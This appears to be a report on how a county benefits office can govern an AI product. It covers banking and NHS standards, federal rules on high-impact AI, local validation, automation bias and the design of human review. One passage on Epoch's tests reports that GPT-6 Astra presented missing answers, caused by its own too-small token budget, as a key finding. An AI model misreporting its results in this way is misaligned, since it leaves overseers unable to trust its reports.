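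The experts examine a model more or less closely depending on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business, which the bank can measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and a model used to meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that isn't. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes material.

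The county can use this scale but has to change which consequences it counts, because SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A wrongful refusal costs a tenant $500 a month and saves the county the same amount, so a product that refused too many people would look like a success on a purely financial scale.

Banks also buy models, and the regulators accept that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methods. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to learn how the model works and what data went into it, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The old guidance, SR 11-7, also expected banks to obtain evidence from the vendor about how it had developed the model and to plan for disruptions at the vendor, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in *Federal Banking Agencies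 Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks were expected to review every model at least once a year, and the board or its delegates to approve the bank's policies annually. SR 26-2 sets no interval for validation and replaces the board's specific duties with a general remark about clear roles and accountability.

None of this is binding. The regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks less sure of that.

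A footnote excludes generative AI, and agentic AI that carries out tasks in several steps, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although these are the models that most institutions are now buying. It leaves each bank to decide, through its own risk management, which controls such tools need. A bank whose language model reads loan applications and recommends decisions therefore has only the footnote to go on, while a bank that scores the same applicants with a statistical model has several pages of guidance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, the regulators planned to ask "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI.

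The exclusion has some justification. Much of model validation compares a numerical estimate with a later outcome, such as a predicted default with an actual one, and there is no obvious outcome to compare with a paragraph of text. But effective challenge, materiality and a written purpose don't depend on the output being a number, and a bank can apply them to a language model without waiting for the regulators.

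### Paired safety standards in English health care

The National Health Service in England has two clinical safety standards for health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, who have to manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, general practices and care providers that deploy the systems. The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018.

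Both standards involve a safety case. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that the safety case has to show that a technology is acceptably safe in a particular clinical setting. A certificate is not enough for this, because a product can meet every technical standard and still be dangerous on a given ward. If a hospital buys software that warns of sepsis, for example, the manufacturer can argue that the warning appears when it should, but only the hospital can argue that somebody will see it at three in the morning.

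NHS bodies must "have regard to" the standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Amendments to the underlying Act changed the duty for information standards to "must comply" in July 2025 and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. However, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the existing versions still carry the weaker duty, and only future revisions are likely to use the new powers. A public consultation on those revisions ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, as announced in NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

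The review began in 2025 with 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Every group wanted the requirements to remain mandatory, and all identified gaps, including in AI governance. They also consistently found the means of enforcement insufficient. NHS England accepts that the current standards do not adequately address AI. The English standards are therefore likely to become more binding, whereas the American banking regulators have just emphasized that theirs have little binding force.

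### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

M-25-21 binds federal agencies, not the county, but it covers the same kind of decision. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including applications for critical federal benefits such as access to public housing. An official who believes that a listed use does not meet the definition must document this for the agency's chief AI officer.

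For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, offer affected people a review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Within the impact assessment, the independent review and the signed acceptance of risk matter most for accountability. A reviewer from the agency who was not involved in the development records any concerns, and the official who accepts the risk receives them before signing. If a use falls short of the minimum practices, the agency must stop it safely.

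A small, short pilot is exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply them where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver needs a written justification, a report to OMB within 30 days, annual recertification and a public summary.

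*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the memorandum with its Biden-era predecessor. The earlier memorandum required public notice in plain language and, for AI that affected people's rights, a way to opt out. The new one has neither as a general requirement. The chief AI officer or an advisory board used to do the independent review, but now any uninvolved colleague can. A colleague may know the work better but might find it harder to say no to a superior.

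The hardest question is what counts as a principal basis. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the justification comes from the official's review (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). OPM wanted to help agencies it considered "overly cautious", and argued that not adopting AI may make hiring slower and worse.

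Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can summarise job candidates and recommend some of them, strongly influencing who is hired, without being subject to the minimum practices. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which she considers much easier to determine (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

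Friedler's test would bring in more systems, including some trivial ones, but officials could apply it without guessing what a colleague was thinking. OPM's reasoning holds only if the review happens, but an official who checks all the data and works through the logic has redone much of the work the tool was supposed to save. An agency that reports both large time savings and a full independent review of every case should have to show how it manages both. The county would need evidence of what caseworkers in the benefit office do with a file before it could rate the product as advisory.

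### How many institutions do this

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, based on inquiries to 28 agencies, gives a mixed record. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor replied.

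Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyses the inventories for 2025, in which 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Of these, 445 were high-impact, and over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The inventories mostly predate the April deadline, though, and an empty field may mean either that an agency had no safeguard or that nobody recorded it. Someone who wants to challenge a decision would find it hard to tell which.

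The figures for hospitals are no better. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders, in which 29% said they enforced AI inventory policies and 22% were confident they could produce a complete audit trail within 30 days. These figures are self-reported, and an auditor might find lower ones. Neither the hospital survey nor the Brookings analysis counts named owners, so the share of institutions where one person can stop a given system is unknown.

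A lack of money and staff explains part of the shortfall. Langevin reports that some chief AI officers are career officials with their own staff, while others hold the post in an acting capacity or alongside an unrelated job. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on parole and probation in Washington, D.C., was still working out its procedure for high-impact AI. Some agencies told the GAO that they had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. An agency without such experts can name an owner and a reviewer, but neither will be able to question the supplier closely.

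### How approvals fail

When nobody can question the supplier, the approval rests on the supplier's documents. The simplest sign is an approval file that would be the same if another county had bought the product. It contains the system card, the vendor's brochure and perhaps a security certificate, but nothing about rent limits or self-employed tenants. Another sign is an independent reviewer who raised no objections. The Department of Energy went further and formally waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It did report the waiver, and it had rated the tool as not high-impact, so little may have been at stake.

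Committees are useful for bringing lawyers, engineers and front-line staff together, but they can approve a system without making anyone responsible for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of hospital governance, recommends that a multidisciplinary committee review the evidence and assign accountable owners. If the committee reviews the evidence but assigns no owner, its minutes record only that the committee approved the system, and each member assumes that someone else is watching it. An auditor can check for this by asking who could switch the system off tonight. If that decision would have to wait for the next committee meeting, the system has no owner.

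Institutions can also lower the rating instead of meeting the requirements. Around the April deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency changed a records system from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Such a change can be correct, since an office assistant that mostly drafts emails may never have belonged in the category. It deserves suspicion when it comes just before a deadline and nothing about the tool has changed. Across the government, 110 uses on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact were left out of the category, according to FedScoop. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025. For more than half of them, the agencies' stated reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Still, among the uses that Brookings could match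 between the two years, 85% of those flagged in 2024 kept their high-impact status.

A tool approved for one purpose may later be used for another. SR 26-2 warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and recommends fresh analysis whenever a bank extends a model to a new use. At the Department of Homeland Security, a revised directive effective September 2026 tells staff to share AI models across the department. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects one part of the department to adopt a model that another part reviewed for a different mission, even though the privacy and civil rights analysis for the new use might be entirely different (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). The directive also lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. A waiver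 must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Bowman points out that it needs no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices and never expires.

In the benefit office, drift would probably begin with a reasonable request, such as the fraud team asking for a login because it has heard that the product reads bank statements well. The signs would be accounts outside the benefits department, or more files going through the product than the office has applications. The record lists fraud detection as an excluded use, so the head of benefits can refuse the login or open a new record with its own purpose, challenge and signature. The original approval cannot carry over, because a mistaken fraud flag could start an investigation of an innocent person, whereas a mistaken recommendation to refuse an application delays a tenant's money.

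## Testing the system on the institution's own cases

The head of benefits has three months to try the product on closed applications. By the end, she needs to know how often it recommends refusing tenants who are entitled to help, and whether self-employed tenants fare worse than others. Neither the system card nor the vendor's brochure includes this information, so the office has to do local validation, which means testing the system on its own cases and in its own workflow.

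### Why good results elsewhere may not carry over

A product that works well in one county can fail in the next. More of the applicants may do seasonal work, with incomes that vary from month to month. The data may also be worse. If the vendor tested on clean PDFs and the county's tenants send phone photos of their bank statements, the model may misread figures that it read correctly in the vendor's tests. The vendor may have written the model's instructions for another state's rules. The product also has to look up rents in the county's database, and if that connection fails, the model may continue without the rent figure.

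Some errors also do more harm than others. A vendor that reports 96% accuracy has probably counted a wrongful award and a wrongful refusal as one mistake each. The county may be able to recover a wrongful award, but a tenant who is wrongly refused may lose her home.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026), an article on evaluating AI in health care, argues that a general-purpose model needs more than a general-purpose evaluation. It attributes most failures of predictive performance in health care to differences between the people in the evaluation and those in actual use.

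Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared models' general benchmark scores with their performance on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. No model met the staff standard on any task.

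The percentages are shares of a checklist. For an earlier round in October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explained that 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task, and that a person who handed in work at 65% would have it rejected or sent back. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget (a cap on how much text a model may process), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benefits product could make a similar mistake by treating a bank statement it failed to open as a sign that the tenant had no proof of income.

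Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, all from one employer, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch had also removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, which makes it a little less surprising that no model passed any of the remaining tasks. It is harder to attribute the 17-point gap to these limits, and a county that had picked its model from the index would have had no reason to expect that gap.

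Even within the benchmarks, a model with a higher overall score can score lower on a particular kind of task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had this problem years ago with a much simpler model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records company, released a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop it. Hundreds of American hospitals began using the model.

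University of Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

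Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can look good by flagging patients doctors have already noticed.

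Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It beat the original at every site. This time the AUC, at 0.82 to 0.92, was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, but results still differed a great deal among the four sites.

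| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

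The hospital has to choose the score that triggers an alert, and the right score for Emory would be wrong for Michigan. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would probably miss far more than the intended 40% of cases. All four systems had fine-tuned the model beforehand, so these figures don't show how it would perform without fine-tuning.

The last column shows a gap that the AUC doesn't reflect. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. A benefits office that tested only complete applications would make its results look better in the same way.

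Measured performance also depends on whether a study counts patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second version over 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Both numbers are valid, but the lower one is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to every alert.

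By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 health care organisations still had the original, four years after the Michigan results.

### How many hospitals test what they buy

Most hospitals that use predictive models do some testing. The American Hospital Association first asked about predictive AI in its 2023 survey. Researchers analysed the answers of 2,425 non-federal hospitals, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those users had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

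These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do, because the answers are self-reported and a hospital that had tested one model out of ten could presumably count itself as testing. A later brief by the US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), supports this. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and most of them evaluated it for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three-quarters reported that several entities were accountable for the evaluation, which may reflect careful oversight, though each entity may also be leaving the work to the others.

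Hospitals that build their own models test them more often than hospitals that buy them, probably because building and testing take the same skills. As a result, the buyers check models least even though they know least about how they work. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* also reports that the researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly treat administrative AI as less risky than clinical tools. The county could easily make the same mistake with a product that only handles paperwork.

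There is much less evidence on language models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) is about generative AI, but its questions about local evaluation concerned hospitals' predictive models. A hospital can have years of practice checking risk scores without ever having checked written summaries. Epoch's exercise is a local validation of current language models, but the tasks were research work, and no one's housing or income depended on the answers.

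### How many files the county needs

Suppose 35,000 of the county's 50,000 applicants are eligible, and the product wrongly recommends refusing 4% of those eligible, or 1,400 people a year. The same mistakes are 2.8% of all 50,000 applications, so the county should ask which figure a vendor is quoting. How many of the 1,400 are refused depends on the caseworkers who review the recommendations.

The county doesn't know the 4% in advance and has to estimate it from a sample. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the number of eligible cases it needs at 95% confidence is roughly:

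*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

With *p* = 0.04 and *m* = 0.01, this gives 3.84 × 0.0384 / 0.0001, or about 1,475 cases. If the product made mistakes in 4% of them, the county could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 3% and 5%, which is 1,050 to 1,750 people a year. About 70% of applicants are eligible, so the office would have to draw about 2,100 applications at random to get 1,475 eligible ones. The other 630 or so would allow a rougher estimate of wrongful awards.

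This sample is big enough for the office as a whole but too small for most groups within it. If self-employed tenants make up 5% of eligible applicants, the sample would contain about 74 of them, and the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the error rate itself. A more exact method gives a range of roughly 1% to 11%. Six mistakes in those 74 cases would suggest that the product fails self-employed tenants twice as often as others, but they could also be due to chance.

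The institution can narrow the margin of error for a group by drawing extra files from it. Halving the margin takes four times as many files, so the gain from each extra file shrinks quickly.

A test that finds no mistakes needs a different calculation, because the formula above would give a margin of zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a vendor demonstrates the product on 50 eligible applicants without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, or 2,100 people a year.

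| Eligible cases tested | Margin if 4% are wrong | Highest plausible rate if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 4.5 points | 4.1% |
| 369 | 2 points | 0.8% |
| 1,475 | 1 point | 0.2% |

A perfect result on 74 self-employed tenants would be just about compatible with the 4% error rate. The margins also account only for chance in which files were drawn, not for somebody picking files for convenience or for wrong answers in them.

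### Running the test

The county should first establish the correct decision for each sampled application, which is harder than getting the statistics right. It can't rely on the old decisions, because caseworkers make mistakes too. Appeal rulings are more reliable but cover only the people who appealed. The office could have two experienced caseworkers decide every sampled application again, without seeing the old decision or the product's recommendation, and ask a third to settle their disagreements. At 15 minutes a file, each of the two would need about 13 weeks, which would take up the whole three months and leave no time for the extra files from self-employed tenants. The head of benefits would have to assign more people or renew the permission.

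Each file should contain only what the office had on the day of the decision. If it includes a later letter explaining the refusal, the product can copy the answer, much as the first sepsis model could pick up on the doctors' suspicions. The office also has to apply the rent limits in force at the time.

A language model may give different answers to the same file, so it makes sense to run some files several times. The office shouldn't let a model grade the results, because Hong found that models rated their own output above better work by people.

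The test also has to cover missing documents, as the county promised in its decision record. The county can take 300 complete applications, remove one document from each and check whether the product flags the gap. If it flags all 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of missed gaps. If it misses 15, the county has found a problem that it could only have guessed at from the system card.

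The county has to put the pass mark in writing before anyone sees the results. It will allow live use only if the product makes no more wrongful refusals than caseworkers do without it. The re-decided files show both error rates, because they also reveal the old mistakes. Suppose the caseworkers had wrongly refused 3% of the eligible applicants and the product would have refused 4%. If the two made their mistakes on different files, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.3 points, and the vendor could fairly say that the gap might be chance. The county therefore has to decide in advance whether such a result counts as a pass. Once the office has spent three months on the test, it could easily decide in the vendor's favor, but the tenants would then carry the risk.

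If the product passes on closed files, it should next run on live applications alongside normal work, with its recommendations hidden from caseworkers. This needs a new signature, since the existing record rules out live applications. A month would bring in about 4,200 applications, along with the blurry photos, failed database connections and new rent limits that old files don't contain. Reviewers can then look at every case where the product and the caseworker disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed, because both can be wrong.

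The office has to run the silent trial before it relies on the product. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so they couldn't test both versions silently. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order them, so some alerts may have been counted as correct because of orders they prompted. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely, but a silent trial would have prevented any such effect.

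### Institutions too small to test

A small institution could reasonably object that it can't afford any of this, because the sample doesn't shrink with the caseload. An office with 1,000 applications a year, 700 of them from eligible tenants, would need more than two years of files to find 1,475 eligible tenants. The large county would spend about 1,050 hours of caseworkers' time on the test, or roughly $53,000 at $50 an hour. If all 1,400 wrongful recommendations became refusals, its tenants would lose $700,000 in a month. The test would cost the small office just as much, but the same error rate there would affect 28 people, who would lose a total of $14,000 a month.

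Hospitals show a similar divide. In the 2023 survey, those with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test locally. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 86% of hospitals in a system used predictive models in 2024, against 37% of independent ones, so many small hospitals avoid the problem by not using the technology. But the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that lacking the technology can lead to a gap in care at rural and independent hospitals with vulnerable patients.

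Small offices could share the work without sharing personal records. In the sepsis study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the researchers pooled only the results. Ten small benefits offices with the same product could each re-decide about 150 eligible cases and together reach the full sample. This works as long as the offices apply the same rules and the vendor has set up the product the same way for each. Even then, the product can fail at one office without the pooled average showing it. The four alert thresholds in the sepsis study average about 29, which would have been suitable for Oregon but is roughly double what Michigan needed.

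Each office would therefore still need to run its own small test. A hundred eligible files are too few to distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 4%, but if the product gets 15 of them wrong, the local setup has a serious problem, and the office will know within a few days of work.

Outside assessors, such as a university or a state auditor, could draw the sample, do the statistics and keep the vendor out of the grading. The office wouldn't have to hire a statistician, but it would still need nearly as much of its caseworkers' time, because someone who knows the local rules has to decide the right answer in each file.

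An office that can't arrange a shared test or an outside one can still choose a less dangerous use. If the product only lists the papers missing from an application, a phone call can usually fix a mistake, and a few dozen files may be enough to check whether the lists are accurate.

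## Setting up human review that can change a decision

The county's local test shows how often the product is wrong, but not how many of its mistakes the caseworkers catch before they sign.

### What a signature requires

Institutions want a person to sign off on a decision because someone has to answer for it. An appeal tribunal can ask a caseworker what she read and why she agreed with a model, but it can't question the model itself. Lawmakers often rely on the same idea. According to ProPublica, many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. EU law gives people some protection against decisions made without any human involvement.

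The caseworker's signature means little if she could not realistically have decided otherwise. She needs time to open the file and enough knowledge of the rules to recognise a mistake. She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the product. If she sees only its summary of a bank statement, she can check the arithmetic but not whether the product misread the statement. And she needs both the authority to overrule a recommendation and an employer who won't penalise her for doing so.

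### What wrong advice does to professionals

Even reviewers who have all this may accept a machine's wrong recommendation. Several recent experiments have measured this tendency, called automation bias, by deliberately giving professionals faulty advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given the errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for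 the other group, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice the average loss. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the physicians would have done alone.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefit office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles and asked each 45 difficult questions about the rules for food stamps. A control group of 31 answered without help and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were correct. Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 27 percentage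 points higher than the control group. Even chatbots that were right 53% to 73% of the time raised scores by 8 points.

Wrong suggestions did a good deal of harm that this average doesn't show. On the easy questions, which the control group answered best, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds, though many of them could have answered correctly on their own. The researchers had asked them not to use outside tools such as Google, so they had little to check the chatbot against. The county's caseworkers might do better, because they would have the file and the rules and they specialise in one programme.

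The caseworkers in Los Angeles also ignored good advice. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. A reviewer who often overrules the machine is therefore not necessarily careful.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

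Some studies are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong AI output harmed pathologists' readings in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so about one in ten of its mistakes caused harm. The county's product would make mistakes far more often than this AI did.

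Physicians in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* worked with real patients, and their notes looked much the same whether or not they had received a chatbot's assessment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment, because the study included no deliberately wrong ones.

### Review designs that help

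Warnings alone seem to achieve little. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some got recommendations from a simple predictive model that used gender and nationality, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They followed it as often as others followed a model without those inputs. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The county could give its caseworkers such guidance, for example by telling them to reopen the calculation whenever a tenant's income varies from month to month.

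*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that worked better. The study gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

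The physicians got both cues together, so the trial can't show which cue helped. A benefits office could use the same traffic light to catch a misread bank statement. It wouldn't help with outdated rent limits, because three models given last year's limits would probably all show green.

Another approach is to show reviewers the evidence behind a recommendation. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* with 66 law students, who checked whether debt collectors had met the legal requirements to win a lawsuit against someone who never responded. Half of the reviews came with an AI's recommendations and quotations from the case file. With this help, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but followed some.

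Citations can also lead people to accept a wrong AI answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then revised their answers after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who had first been right abandoned the correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where they did not. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may have been more convincing for other reasons.

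The kind of source may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The law students saw quotations from the file they were judging and could check whether a payment date was there. The physicians saw guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and a genuine textbook passage can be about the wrong condition. This is a reason for the county to highlight the line in the tenant's own bank statement that puts her over the income limit. But a reviewer can't tell from a quotation that the product never received a document, so the screen should also list everything the tenant uploaded and mark what the product failed to open.

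The county could go further and hide the recommendation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers to fact-check sentences that an AI was unsure about. Workers who saw only the AI's search results and selected evidence were more accurate than workers without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with the AI's reasoning or confidence made workers rely too much on the AI. After more practice, workers no longer benefited from seeing only the evidence, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. A design that works in the first month may therefore need retesting a year later.

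A less drastic version is to have the caseworker record a provisional decision before she sees the recommendation. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The order may matter less than expected, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses both as a first opinion and as a second one.

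### The county's review workload

The product recommends refusing 14,900 applications a year. Of these, 13,500 come from ineligible applicants and 1,400 from tenants entitled to help, so 9.4% of the recommended refusals are wrong. A caseworker who agreed with every recommended refusal would be right about nine times out of ten, so she would have little reason to doubt the next recommendation.

Reviewing all of them takes about 2,480 hours a year at ten minutes each, or about 500 hours at two minutes. At $50 an hour, the shorter review would save the county about $99,000 a year. But if each wrongful refusal costs a tenant $500 a month for three months, 67 extra refusals would cost tenants more than the county saved.

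None of these experiments shows what share of mistakes a benefits caseworker would catch in ten minutes or in two. If the county's caseworkers catch 40% of the wrong recommendations, they overturn 560, and the county still refuses 840 eligible tenants.

| Wrong refusals caught | Eligible tenants still refused | Share of recommended refusals overruled, if reviewers overrule only wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
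| 0% | 1,400 | 0% |
| 25% | 1,050 | 2.3% |
| 40% | 840 | 3.8% |
| 80% | 280 | 7.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 9.4% |

The vendor might welcome the figure of 840. Caseworkers without the product might wrongly refuse 3% of the 35,000 eligible applicants, or 1,050 people. The product alone, at 4%, would do worse, but the product and the review together would do better. This is a reasonable argument for the product, because tenants care about the final decision. But it works only if caseworkers catch more than 25% of the product's mistakes and don't refuse eligible tenants whom the product would have approved. The county has to test its caseworkers as well as the product before it can accept the argument.

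### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Software flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match a list of accepted reasons for the procedure, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. Denying 300,000 claims at that speed takes 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours if doctors spent ten minutes on each.

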